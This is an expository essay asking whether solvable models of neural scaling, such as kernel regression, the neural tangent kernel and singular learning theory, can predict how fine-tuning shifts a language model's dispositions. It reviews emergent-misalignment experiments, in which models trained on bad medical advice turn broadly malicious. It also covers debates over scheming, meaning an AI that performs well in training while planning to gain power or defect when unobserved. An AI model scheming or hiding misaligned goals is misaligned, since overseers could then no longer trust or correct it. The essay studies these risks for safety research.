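# Can solvable models of neural scaling tell us how a model's learned dispositions generalize?

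## The models, the behaviors and the question

Solvable models of neural scaling are simplified learning systems whose training outcome researchers can calculate by formula. Researchers use them to explain scaling laws, the regular patterns, usually power laws, in which a neural network's average error falls as its data, size or computing power grows. Some of them also expect the theory to help make AI safe. Average error is not enough for that purpose, because safety depends on how a behavior learned in training carries over to situations the training data does not cover. It is an open question whether solvable models can help explain this.

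Suppose a company is about to fine-tune a language model on bad medical advice, and someone wants to predict how it will then answer a question about politics. In a very similar experiment at OpenAI, described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 health questions with wrong answers. In one example, a user asks about nosebleeds after the sauna, and the subtly wrong answer recommends taking a daily low-dose aspirin beforehand to thin the blood. The researchers then gave the model 44 test prompts, including "What are your political beliefs?", and counted the answers that showed malice toward people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The count rose substantially, but it did not rise when they trained the model on correct health answers instead. The score pools all 44 prompts, of which about ten concern health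 and about seven ask for opinions or preferences, so we can't tell from it how the training affected answers about politics.

Several guesses look reasonable. Perhaps nothing happens, since nosebleeds have no bearing on elections. Perhaps bad health advice is associated with one political camp, and the model drifts toward that camp. Or perhaps the model turns nasty about everything.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) report the closest measurement in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 100 food-safety questions with pseudoscientific answers, then had a second model grade its political answers for extremity from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.09 to 0.63 on questions that probe for hard-right views and from 0.11 to 0.60 on questions that probe for hard-left views, so the model agreed with challenges to the mainstream from both the right and the left. Many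 of the prompts invited extreme answers, but 69% of its answers to eight neutral ones ("What do you think about" some group) were still extreme, compared with none of the original model's. The trained model also scored 16 percentage points lower on a test of school arithmetic, so part of the change may be due to general damage to the model.

The effects of fine-tuning on milder data can also be hard to predict by intuition. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a model to name teams from the American South as its favorites and another to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become conservative and the second liberal. Instead, both copies' political answers shifted from the original model's in much the same way, with no clear partisan direction. The copies may simply have learned to voice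 opinions, or become less coherent.

### Dispositions and held-out accuracy

A disposition, such as honesty or a readiness to cheat, is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. People say that both dispositions and classifiers "generalize", but the word means very different things in the two cases.

Engineers measure held-out accuracy by training a model on part of the data and testing it on the rest. Both parts come from the same distribution, P, and the result is an average over P. For the medical model, this test measures how reliably it gives bad medical advice to new patients. The political question comes from another distribution, Q, for which the training data contain no labels. Two models can score identically on P but differ arbitrarily on Q, and more medical data might not distinguish them. Most political questions also have no correct answer from which to compute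 an error.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a benchmark. If a model trained on bad medical advice gives more bad medical advice, the benchmark treats that as behavior within the training domain and doesn't count it. It also tracks capability separately, because a loss of capability can look like a worsening of character. The same bad data affected different models very differently, which is a reason not to look at the data alone. With thirteen datasets and one training recipe, the average shift toward bad behavior, on a scale where 1 is the worst attainable, ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another. Some of that range may be an artifact, since the most affected model also lost capability and the training method left much of the least affected model untouched.

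Those models had already been trained before the experiment. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, in which the network learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores given to its own answers. Wang and colleagues attribute their result to this earlier training. Pretraining text is full of characters, or personas, each with its own style, values and habits, and a network learns to enact them by predicting the text. Fine-tuning on wrong advice strengthens the personas that make wrong advice more likely, which also strengthens their other habits. On this account, the political answer depends on associations that the network learned in pretraining and that nobody can see by reading the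 medical data.

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after a model is fine-tuned on narrow bad examples. In subliminal learning, a related puzzle, a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to the trait. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) conclude from their experiments in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that the field needs a science that can predict when and why such effects occur.

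Such a prediction would *constrain* the disposition, meaning it would use quantities measurable before training to rule out or quantify some behavior on new inputs.

### Four solvable models

Linear regression is the simplest learner in the family. The output is a weighted sum of the input's components, f(x) = w·x, and training picks the weights w that minimize the squared error on the examples. When there are more weights than examples, many choices of w fit perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce the error, then ends at the minimum-norm solution if it starts from zero. This is the solution that changes the weights least. It has a useful form:

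f(x) = α₁(x₁·x) + α₂(x₂·x) + … + αₙ(xₙ·x)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs and the α's are numbers that training determines. The output depends on a new input only through its inner products with the training inputs. If the new input is unlike the training data in the sense that it lies at right angles to every training input, the output stays at zero however long training lasts.

Kernel regression keeps this form but replaces the inner product with a more flexible measure of similarity. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are for the learner, and so how much training on one changes the output on the other. The prediction becomes f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x). The α's come from solving one system of linear equations built from the target values and the similarities among the training inputs.

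Some invented numbers show what this buys. Let f measure how far an answer shifts toward the bad kind, and let every medical example demand a shift of 1. Give each example a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with every other medical example and 0.1 with the political question. Solving the equations for n examples gives a political shift of

0.1n / (1 + 0.5(n − 1))

In this toy model, training on one example of bad medical advice shifts the political answer by 0.1, ten examples shift it by 0.18, and six thousand shift it by 0.20. More examples cannot push the shift above 0.20, which is the ratio of the two similarities, 0.1 to 0.5. Anyone who knows the kernel can therefore work out before training how far the medical examples will shift the political answer.

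A random-feature model adds model size as a variable. It is a network with one hidden layer of N units, whose incoming weights are random and fixed. Only the last, linear layer learns, so training is again linear regression, but on N random transformations of the input instead of the input itself. As N grows, the inner product of two transformed inputs, divided by N, converges to a fixed kernel. Theorists can then calculate how average error depends on both the number of examples and the number of units, which is the kind of relation a scaling law describes.

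In all three of these models the notion of similarity is fixed before training. Deep linear networks are the simplest case in which it is not. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, define them by removing every nonlinearity from an ordinary network, which leaves a product of matrices:

f(x) = W_L W_{L−1} … W₁x

The output is still linear in x. It is not linear in the weights, because the layers multiply one another, and this changes how learning unfolds. Take the smallest case, a two-layer network with one weight in each layer, both starting from the same small value. Write u for their product and s for the value of u that fits the data. With suitable units of time, gradient descent in very small steps gives

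du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is small it grows slowly, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. It then speeds up and finally levels off at s. The time this takes is roughly inversely proportional to s. With suitable data and starting weights, the training of a larger network splits into many such equations, one for each independent pattern linking inputs to outputs. The network learns strong patterns before weak ones. Simon and colleagues trace this result to 2014 work by Saxe and colleagues, and report that ordinary nonlinear networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

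### The neural tangent kernel

None of these four is a language model. The bridge to real networks is a first-order expansion. Write θ for all of a network's weights and θ₀ for their values before training. If training moves the weights only a little, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how much the output on x would change if each weight moved slightly. Now take one gradient step on a single training example x₁. The weights move along ∇f(x₁; θ₀), by an amount proportional to the error on x₁. Put that movement into the expansion, and the output on any other input x changes by

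(learning rate) × (error on x₁) × ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x₁; θ₀)

The last factor is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the inner product of the network's parameter gradients on two inputs. If the gradients for the medical example and the political question point in a similar direction, training on one changes the network's output on the other, but if they are at right angles, it has no effect to first order.

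*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the formula takes three lines to derive but looks hopeless to use, because the kernel is a sum over every parameter, depends on the random starting weights, and changes during training. The classical theory removes these difficulties by making idealized assumptions. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists them: hidden layers of infinite width, special scaling factors, an infinitesimal learning rate, unlimited training time, and weights that barely move. Under those conditions the kernel stays fixed, and training on squared error becomes kernel regression.

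A kernel can also be measured. The empirical kernel is the NTK computed on an actual trained network rather than derived for an idealized one. For the medical puzzle, θ₀ would be the assistant's weights just before the new fine-tuning. An engineer would choose one number to follow, such as the log-probability of one political answer minus that of another, and compare its gradient with the gradients on the medical examples. Language models are not trained on squared error, so the kernel regression formula does not carry over exactly, but the step-by-step account does for as long as the first-order expansion holds.

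Whether it holds depends on the kind of training. In lazy training, a network's internal features stay almost unchanged, and many tiny weight changes add up to a new output. In rich training, the features change to fit the data. The same network can do either. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a 200-unit network learns to imitate a three-unit one. When the 200-unit network's output is scaled by a large multiplier, its error falls though its weights hardly move, whereas with a small multiplier the weights grow and cluster around the directions that the three-unit network uses. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) finds that the lazier a network is, the more training symbols it needs to learn to judge whether two symbols are the same. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) tracks how features evolve in the lazy regime and questions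 whether "lazy" is the right word.

With a frozen kernel, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects the outcome, and *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* concludes that this "cannot be the crux of deep learning". That seems right for pretraining, which builds the features, but it is less clear for fine-tuning. A kernel measured after pretraining contains those features, including whatever links medicine to politics, and a short fine-tuning run might leave them in place. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language-model fine-tuning is close to linear in this sense.

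### Who builds the theory

Most of this work comes from university groups, and much of it borrows methods from statistical physics. One of the most productive is the Pehlevan Group at Harvard, led by Cengiz Pehlevan. It is affiliated with Harvard's engineering school, its Center for Brain Science, its Kempner Institute for the study of natural and artificial intelligence, and a Simons Foundation collaboration on the physics of learning. The title of Pehlevan's 2025 talk to physicists, *Solvable models of scaling and emergence in deep learning*, is a fair description of the program. The group's *Publications* list for 2026 includes work on regression, in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt), transfer between tasks and the poisoning of pretraining data. The group is open about how simplified its models are, and its news page presented the regression work as *A toy model to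 understand how AI learns* (2026).

Simon and thirteen colleagues, from Berkeley, New York University, Stanford and elsewhere, call their program "learning mechanics" and list "rigorous foundations for AI safety work" among its goals. Two of the fourteen often publish with Pehlevan.

### Three questions

A theorem can be true and confirmed by experiment without helping to solve the medical puzzle. We can tell which results constrain a disposition by asking three questions.

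*Does the result concern behavior on inputs unlike the training data?* A scaling law for average error usually does not. If one in a million test inputs is a political question, the model's answers to all such questions could change from mild to vicious with almost no effect on the average error. The toy kernel calculation above meets this criterion because it assigns a number to an input from outside the training domain.

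*Can someone measure its inputs in a real language model before training?* The toy calculation meets this test only if real similarities replace the invented ones. The test is harder for deep linear networks to meet, because the strengths of the patterns are well defined for a matrix but have no obvious counterpart in a conversation about elections.

An example from outside the solvable models shows that suitable inputs can exist. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used models' internal activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the center of the fine-tuning data. They did this before the harmful fine-tuning began, for four datasets, one of which was bad medical advice. The closer a prompt lay to the center, the more "evil" the answers were after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness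 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates the method's predictive power, because it describes averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and comes from whichever layer of the network correlated best, though many other layers showed the same pattern.

*Has its prediction beaten a simpler guess?* *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 5,000 questions of the form "will fine-tuning this model on this dataset increase this failure?". The answer is yes for about 22% of the test set, so a forecaster who always says no is right about 78% of the time without examining the model or the dataset. On a version with equal numbers of yes and no answers, leading language models did about as well as chance, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.8% and Fable 5 at 51.0%. In the best method, which reached 69.7%, an AI auditor reads the dataset and rates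 how coherently and how broadly it pushes toward misbehavior. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with the usual frequency of that failure and the model's own rate before fine-tuning. The outcomes come from multiple-choice tests, which are only a proxy for open conversation. Even so, the 69.7% gives kernel-based forecasts a baseline to beat, set by a method that uses no theory of learning.

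Graham and colleagues offer an alternative that takes even less compute. They put five of the training examples into the prompt of the unmodified model and looked at how its other answers changed. In their political experiments, this usually predicted the direction of the change from fine-tuning but underestimated its size, and sometimes it showed no change on a topic where fine-tuning later produced a large one. Training a model on examples of insecure code causes broad misbehavior, but putting such examples in the prompt did not. A good theory could be useful in the cases where prompting predicts poorly. To compare the two methods on the medical model, a researcher could show the original assistant five of the bad health answers, ask it about politics, and check whether a calculation from its gradients predicts the fine-tuned model's replies better than the prompted replies do.

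## Arguments for and against the theory's relevance

Simon and colleagues make the fullest case for developing a theory of this kind, giving scientific, practical and safety reasons. The scientific reason is that a theory developed to understand a technology can explain much more than that technology, as thermodynamics did after the invention of steam engines. The practical reason is that theory could replace some of the trial and error in training large models.

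On safety, they argue briefly that some regulation of AI will probably be necessary, and that it is difficult to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly. A theory that identified the important variables in a large model would help with oversight and control. They also hope to support mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal features and circuits that produce a trained network's behavior. Interpretability researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and that only a small fraction of features matter for any one input. A mathematical account of training could show when these assumptions hold.

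In an interview with Imbue, the AI company that funds Simon's research, his coauthor Daniel Kunin compared machine learning with civil engineering. An engineer designs the bridge itself and can work out when it will fall, whereas someone who trains a network chooses only the data, the architecture and the learning rule, and training produces the model from those. Kunin wants a theory that connects those choices to the finished model. Simon said he was never quite sure how much to emphasize regulation as a motive for his work. He was more certain that people need some grounded way to reason about AI systems that make high-stakes decisions in real time.

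These are reasonable arguments for understanding in general, but none of them claims that theory will let a company predict how its assistant's honesty carries over from one kind of question to another. The closest is data attribution, which the paper lists among the uses that theory already has. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output, and some of its methods use the neural tangent kernel. It reverses the medical calculation by starting from a political answer and tracing it back to the health examples that contributed to it.

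### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues also answer the objection that only a model's high-level behavior matters, and that a theory of weights and gradients is too low-level to capture it. They reply that deep learning can be studied at several levels, and compare their own theory to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect all three to be necessary, but concede that their theory is the farthest from psychology, with interpretability in between. They also say that a mechanics of learning will be too low-level to answer important questions of meaning on its own.

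In the Imbue interview, Simon defended low-level explanation with an example from the brain. He said that explaining cognition from quantum physics alone is very difficult, but that it is impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic physics.

The example supports the view that physics is necessary somewhere, but it doesn't show that people who study cognition need more of it. Critics of alignment research similarly argue that a complete theory of transistors would not lead anyone to the game of Tetris, because too many layers of abstraction separate the two, and people had to invent each layer separately. If dispositions relate to gradients as Tetris relates to transistors, solvable models could succeed completely and still leave the medical puzzle unsolved.

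An argument from training dynamics to features, and from features to character, would also have a gap, because "feature" has no formal definition yet. Simon and colleagues list defining it as one of their ten open problems, and they note that interpretability is still mostly qualitative.

The kernel calculation in the previous section may offer a shorter route, because it computes the change in one answer directly from gradients, without identifying a feature or persona. Whether it works on real language models needs to be tested, but the possibility of such a route means that the distance between levels can't by itself settle whether the theory is relevant.

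### What the critics say

The most obvious objection to solvable models is that they leave out too much. Kernel regression has inputs, target values and a measure of similarity, but no goals and no characters to enact. It also learns once, from scratch, whereas post-training changes a network already trained on an enormous body of text. If Wang and colleagues are right that training on bad medical advice strengthens personas from pretraining, then the models omit what determines the political answer. When the interviewer at Imbue remarked that kernel theory doesn't apply that well to anything realistic, Simon agreed.

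This objection is very strong against a kernel derived for an idealized random network, which has not been trained on text and so can't contain an association between quack medicine and extremism, but it is weaker against a kernel measured on the assistant itself, which could reflect the personas. Simon and colleagues don't claim to have a theory of whole language models, which they expect to take considerable time. In the near term, they hope for "local theories" of small pieces of the system.

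*Quick Paper Review*, an online review of their paper, questions how useful those pieces have been. It mainly argues that the theory has mostly "retrodicted" facts that experimenters already knew. This matters because a theorist who knows the right answer can keep adjusting a simplified model until it gives that answer.

The reviewer allows one exception, the maximal update parametrization, or µP. This is a rule for changing the learning rate and the size of the starting weights as a network gets wider. It lets engineers find good settings on a small, cheap network and reuse them on a large one. The reviewer adds that people could have found the rule by experiment or with a very simple toy model, and that engineers had told the reviewer academic theory was of no practical use for language models. Simon, however, told Imbue that developers used µP a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5.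 Even if he is right, µP only helps an engineer reach a low average error, which doesn't determine the model's dispositions.

*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for a science of training dynamics, answers skeptics that approximate theories can still make useful predictions, citing scaling laws and networks' bias toward simple solutions. Scaling laws have the same limitation as µP, since they describe average error. The simplicity bias is a better candidate for explaining how dispositions generalize, because it concerns which of several well-fitting solutions a network will learn.

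The review's most damaging objection to using learning mechanics for safety is that it offers no hope of revealing the algorithm that any particular network has learned, let alone of serving as a rigorous tool for auditing that network. Simon and colleagues themselves describe their aim as accurately predicting coarse statistics in the average case, but a company about to release a model wants to know about that model, including what it does in rare cases.

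One commenter under *Quick Paper Review* instead took the theory's failure to connect with the most advanced language models as a sign that the important complexity lies in the data. The commenter reasoned that the mathematics is now sophisticated enough to support this inference, whereas with a worse theory nobody could tell whether to blame the data or the learning process. As an example of what is missing, the commenter noted that writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but it is unclear how anyone could work this out in advance given only a loss function for each task.

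The reviewer had three answers. First, theory was already sophisticated in 2016, when a well-known result showed that networks can fit random labels, even though nothing learned from such labels generalizes. So researchers knew a decade ago that a theory of generalization must refer to the structure of what the network is learning. Second, simple toy models of how networks pack many features into few dimensions have been more productive than the heavy mathematics, and at least one leading AI company uses techniques derived from them. Third, the failure of one kind of theory is no reason to expect another kind to succeed. The reviewer added that data can't be the whole explanation, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data.

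The fine-tuning data don't fully explain the medical puzzle, because Domingues and colleagues found that the same bad data barely shifted some models and shifted others a great deal. But those models also had different pretraining data, so we can't tell whether the difference comes from that data or from how each network learns. Simon and colleagues think the field needs a theory of both. The commenter's example about programming languages supports this view. A measured kernel, which depends on both the network and its past data, could quantify the kind of similarity in that example.

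### Singular learning theory

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) start from the data too, but they connect it to values through the network's internal structure. They argue that patterns in the training data shape this structure, which determines how the model behaves in new situations. Two networks can perform equally well in training while computing their answers in essentially different ways, so testing alone can't establish that a model is safe. Most current alignment methods, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, work by changing the effective training data. On this view, they program the model indirectly, through steps nobody understands well.

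The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed over more than two decades. It describes Bayesian inference, in which every setting of the weights has a probability that rises or falls with how well it fits the data. Consider two solutions, u and v. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think of u as simple but misaligned and of v as complex but aligned. Write ℓ for a solution's average loss on n training examples and λ for its complexity, which the theory calls the local learning coefficient. A solution has a low λ if it lies in a broad basin, where many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well. For large n, the probability of the region around u is roughly proportional to

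exp(−n ℓ(u)) × n^(−λ(u))

The same expression holds for v. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives the log-odds of u over v:

n(ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) log n

The first term is negative if v fits better, which favors v, and the second is positive if u is simpler, which favors u. Because n grows faster than log n, the better-fitting solution is eventually favored, but the simpler one can be favored until n is large.

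As an invented example, suppose the two solutions' complexities differ by 10, and the simpler, misaligned solution incurs one extra unit of loss on each training example that exposes it. If one example in a hundred exposes it, the simpler solution remains preferred until there are about 9,100 examples. If one in a thousand does, it remains preferred until there are about 117,000. If none do, the first term is zero, and adding data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for the simpler solution.

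That last case resembles the medical puzzle, where the training data might not distinguish a model that gives bad advice about health from one that is malicious on every topic. The formula favors whichever model has the lower λ, so it does concern behavior on inputs unlike the training data.

The formula is much harder to use in practice. Researchers estimate λ at a particular setting of the weights, so they would first have to train a model to each of the two solutions. The example also assumes that the simple solution is the misaligned one, which the mathematics doesn't require. Real networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient on small random batches of examples and doesn't necessarily find the solutions that Bayesian inference would favor. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on small transformers,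 the type of network behind language models. Training first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to a memorizing solution with a higher one, as the formula predicts if training steps play the role of data. In this experiment, though, the simple solution was the one that generalized.

Reinforcement learning adds a further complication because the model's actions help determine the data it learns from. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to that setting and discusses a more concrete case. Companies often train a reward model on human preferences and then use its scores to train the assistant. Reward models can learn to favor longer responses instead of learning what makes a response good. If the length rule fits the preference data about equally well, the formula predicts that training will favor it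 as the simpler pattern. The preference for length can at least be measured, but researchers already knew about it, so this is another explanation after the fact.

### Counting arguments about scheming

People have already used results about simplicity to argue about the goals of future AI systems. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the arguments for expecting an AI to *scheme*, which means performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for goals that extend beyond the training task. Carlsmith thought theory was useful because direct evidence might be scarce, since a schemer would try to avoid detection. A company might train a roughly human-level model before anyone has caught a schemer that arose naturally, and it would still have to decide how far to trust the model.

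Many of the arguments depend on counting. A model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because earning high reward during training is the best way to achieve it. There are therefore "more" schemers that earn high reward, so without other information we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which we should only give the possibility substantial weight because there are many ways to end up with a schemer.

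Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion. Take a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers on nearly all the other pairs. Counting them would lead us to expect the network to memorize the examples without learning to add, yet trained networks generalize to new sums.

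Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, so ordinary training must avoid them for some other reason. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. These networks fit the training set almost perfectly but scored near chance on new examples. Their weights were often close to those found by ordinary training, yet ordinary training scored 98.5%, so SGD doesn't pick at random among the functions that fit.

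Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose arguments about scheming were among those criticized, objected that his critics had counted the wrong things. Training searches over weights, and many settings of the weights can produce the same function. A simple function leaves many weights free to take any value, so it corresponds to more settings than a complicated one. If we count settings, we should expect generalization, and the comparison with memorizing networks no longer refutes counting arguments in general. This seems right to me, but Hubinger and his critics also agreed that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to count the settings that produce schemers.

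Each side also appealed to more specific results about what networks tend to learn. Belrose and Pope cited a bias toward low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. They concluded that this bias counts against scheming, because a schemer would have to change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with misbehaving. Solvable models support a bias of this general type. Canatar and colleagues, whose work Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite, showed that kernel regression and infinitely wide networks learn some patterns faster than others, in an order set by the structure of the data.

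The step from there to scheming is doubtful, because whether two inputs differ "a little" depends on how the network represents them. Language models easily learn to help with one request and refuse another that differs by a word, and the two requests can be far apart in the features that the model has learned. The same could be true of "this is a test" and "this is not a test". A theorem about frequency can't be applied to scheming without measuring how far apart those two situations are in the model's representation.

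They also cited evidence that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. This may limit what a network can do in a single pass, but it matters much less for a model that writes out its reasoning, since each pass can build on the text already written.

In his discussion of simplicity, Carlsmith considers results that might favor schemers. He cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who treat SGD as roughly equivalent to sampling random weights and keeping those that fit the data. In experiments on small networks with binary inputs, random weights tended to produce simple functions, meaning ones whose outputs can be compressed more. A theoretical result called the Levin bound also suggests a bias toward simple functions. It caps the probability of a function f at about 2^(−K(f)), up to a constant factor, where K(f)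 is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. Carlsmith suspects that the bound is close to trivial and finds the experiments more substantive, but says he has not looked into either in depth.

If training favors simplicity, it might favor schemers, because SGD could give them whatever long-term goal is simplest. Carlsmith argued that a capable model already has concepts such as honesty and reward, so it only needs a pointer to one of them to make it a goal. With 2^50 concepts to choose from, an average pointer needs at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, he estimated that the simplest scheming goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He also noted that a schemer might need extra parameters to reason about when to defect.

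Fifty parameters are a negligible share of the model's capacity. But if each additional bit halved a goal's probability, as it would if the Levin bound were tight, a 50-bit advantage would make the simpler goal about a quadrillion times more likely. So the same difference in complexity can be trivial or decisive, depending on how strongly training favors simplicity. None of the results that either side cited measures the strength of this bias in a large language model. Simon and colleagues write that researchers have characterized the bias precisely only in highly specific settings, and they list the general question as open.

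A further difficulty is that results from simple agents may not carry over to models capable of scheming. In a later exchange under Belrose and Pope's essay, one commenter described a game-playing agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right and ignore the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games, the agent learned to seek it, as intended, even though astronomically many stranger rules also fit those games. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that agents of this kind are far too simple to scheme. A capable schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its goal is, so moving the coin would not expose it.

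In the formula from singular learning theory, moving the coin gives the wrong rule a higher loss, so the data can outweigh a preference for simplicity. A perfect schemer has no higher loss than an honest model on any training example, so the choice between them depends on the bias. Experiments in which networks generalize well to held-out examples don't show which one the bias favors, because both would pass. Belrose and Pope put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is far more confident than these results allow, but the results don't support a high estimate either. A post from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, takes up the same form of argument about the goals of superintelligent systems.

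Belrose and Pope also suggest a view of goals that would give solvable models a larger role. They doubt that an AI contains a goal as a separate part that causes its behavior. They think talk of goals summarizes patterns in what the system does. If so, a theory that predicted a network's outputs across enough new situations would already be a theory of its goals, and nobody would need to find a goal inside the network. They leave open which patterns in the training data become more influential in unfamiliar situations, such as whether the medical model's habit of giving bad health advice will show up in its politics.

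## Theorems about average loss and scale

A theorist can use a solvable model to calculate which patterns a learner picks up first and how much error remains before it learns the rest. The calculation splits the target, the function the learner is supposed to learn, into separate parts called eigenmodes.

### Eigenmodes and learnability

Once we fix the distribution that the training inputs come from, we can write a kernel as a sum:

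K(x, x′) = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …

Each eigenmode φᵢ is a pattern that assigns a number to every input. Its eigenvalue λᵢ (unrelated to the λ of singular learning theory) measures how much that pattern contributes to the similarity between two inputs. The product of any two different modes averages to zero over the training distribution. In the earlier medical advice calculation, one mode is the pattern that all the medical examples share. With 6,000 examples, its eigenvalue is about 6,000 times that of any pattern that distinguishes the examples from one another.

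The target is also a sum of modes, f = v₁φ₁ + v₂φ₂ + …. If we scale every mode so that its square averages 1, then vᵢ² is the part of the target's variance that mode i carries. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, work out how much of each mode kernel regression learns from n random examples. They call this the mode's learnability:

Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

On average, the learner gives mode i the coefficient Lᵢvᵢ instead of the correct vᵢ. It ignores a mode with learnability 0 and fully learns a mode with learnability 1. The constant κ is the same for every mode and depends on the amount of data. Without regularization, κ takes whatever value makes the learnabilities add up to the number of examples:

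L₁ + L₂ + … = n

Each new example therefore adds one unit of learnability, which is divided among the modes. This sum rule is an exact theorem, but the formula for Lᵢ relies on approximating the modes' values as independent Gaussian random numbers. Experiments support the formula.

An invented example has ten strong modes with eigenvalue 1 and a thousand weak ones with eigenvalue 0.01. With 100 examples, κ is 0.1, so each strong mode has a learnability of 0.91 and each weak one 0.09. The weak modes still account for 91 of the 100 units of total learnability because there are so many of them. The learner needs about 510 examples to get halfway to the correct coefficient on each weak mode.

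The expected test error follows from the learnabilities:

E = E₀ × [(1 − L₁)²v₁² + (1 − L₂)²v₂² + … + label noise]

Here E₀ = n / (n − L₁² − L₂² − …). This factor, about 1.2 in the example, is greater than 1 and accounts for overfitting, in which the learner fits coincidences in the sample. After 100 examples, the error is 1% of the target's variance if the target consists only of strong modes and 99% if it consists only of weak ones. For weak enough modes, a few examples are worse than none, because the learner attributes the pattern to stronger modes that happen to fit the sample.

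Simon, Dickens and colleagues compared these formulas with trained networks, most of which had four hidden layers of 500 units, on synthetic tasks and on pairs of image classes. The predicted learnabilities and errors were close to the measured ones, and on one task they stayed close when the networks were only 20 units wide. Simon (2021), in *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization*, adds that nobody knows the eigenmodes of the neural tangent kernel except in the simplest cases.

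The sum rule can show before training that a kernel can't learn some functions well from a given number of examples. One such function is the parity of d bits, which flips whenever any one bit flips. For a large family of kernels, including those of ordinary fully connected networks, parity is the least learnable of 2^(d−1) modes, so its learnability is at most n/2^(d−1). With 21 bits, no such kernel can get the error below a quarter of the variance with fewer than about 524,000 examples. A similar bound for a secret trigger for bad behavior would be useful, but this one requires a kernel that treats all directions in the input space alike, and a kernel measured on a pretrained language model does not.

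### From eigenvalues to scaling laws

A power law in the eigenvalues leads to a power law in the error. Suppose the eigenvalue of mode k falls as k^(−b), and the variance that mode k carries falls as k^(−a), with a greater than 1. Learnability drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around the mode whose eigenvalue equals κ. Because the learnabilities add up to n, this drop must come at roughly mode n. The learner therefore acquires about the first n modes, and the error is roughly the variance in the rest:

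(n+1)^(−a) + (n+2)^(−a) + … ≈ n^(−(a−1)) / (a−1)

If a is 1.5, for example, the error falls as n^(−0.5), and quadrupling the data halves it.

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, add training time and model size. Their learner has N parameters and is given only N random mixtures of the modes, so it can fit at most about the first N modes. With unlimited data and time, its error falls as N^(−(a−1)). Gradient descent learns mode k in a time proportional to 1/λₖ, or k^b, so by time t it has learned about t^(1/b) modes and the error has fallen as t^(−(a−1)/b). When b is greater than 1, extra steps reduce the error more slowly than extra parameters do, so the best use of more compute is to increase the steps faster than the parameters. The error then falls as C^(−(a−1)/(1+b)), where compute C is the number of parameters times the number of steps.

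They tested the compute formula on networks that sorted images from CIFAR-5M, a large collection of small images, into animate and inanimate objects. They measured b as about 2.0 and a − 1 as about 0.15 from the kernel before training, and these values give a compute exponent of 0.05. Linearized versions of the networks, whose features can't change, matched this prediction closely. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the error takes about a million times as much compute. Ordinary networks trained on the same task improved much faster.

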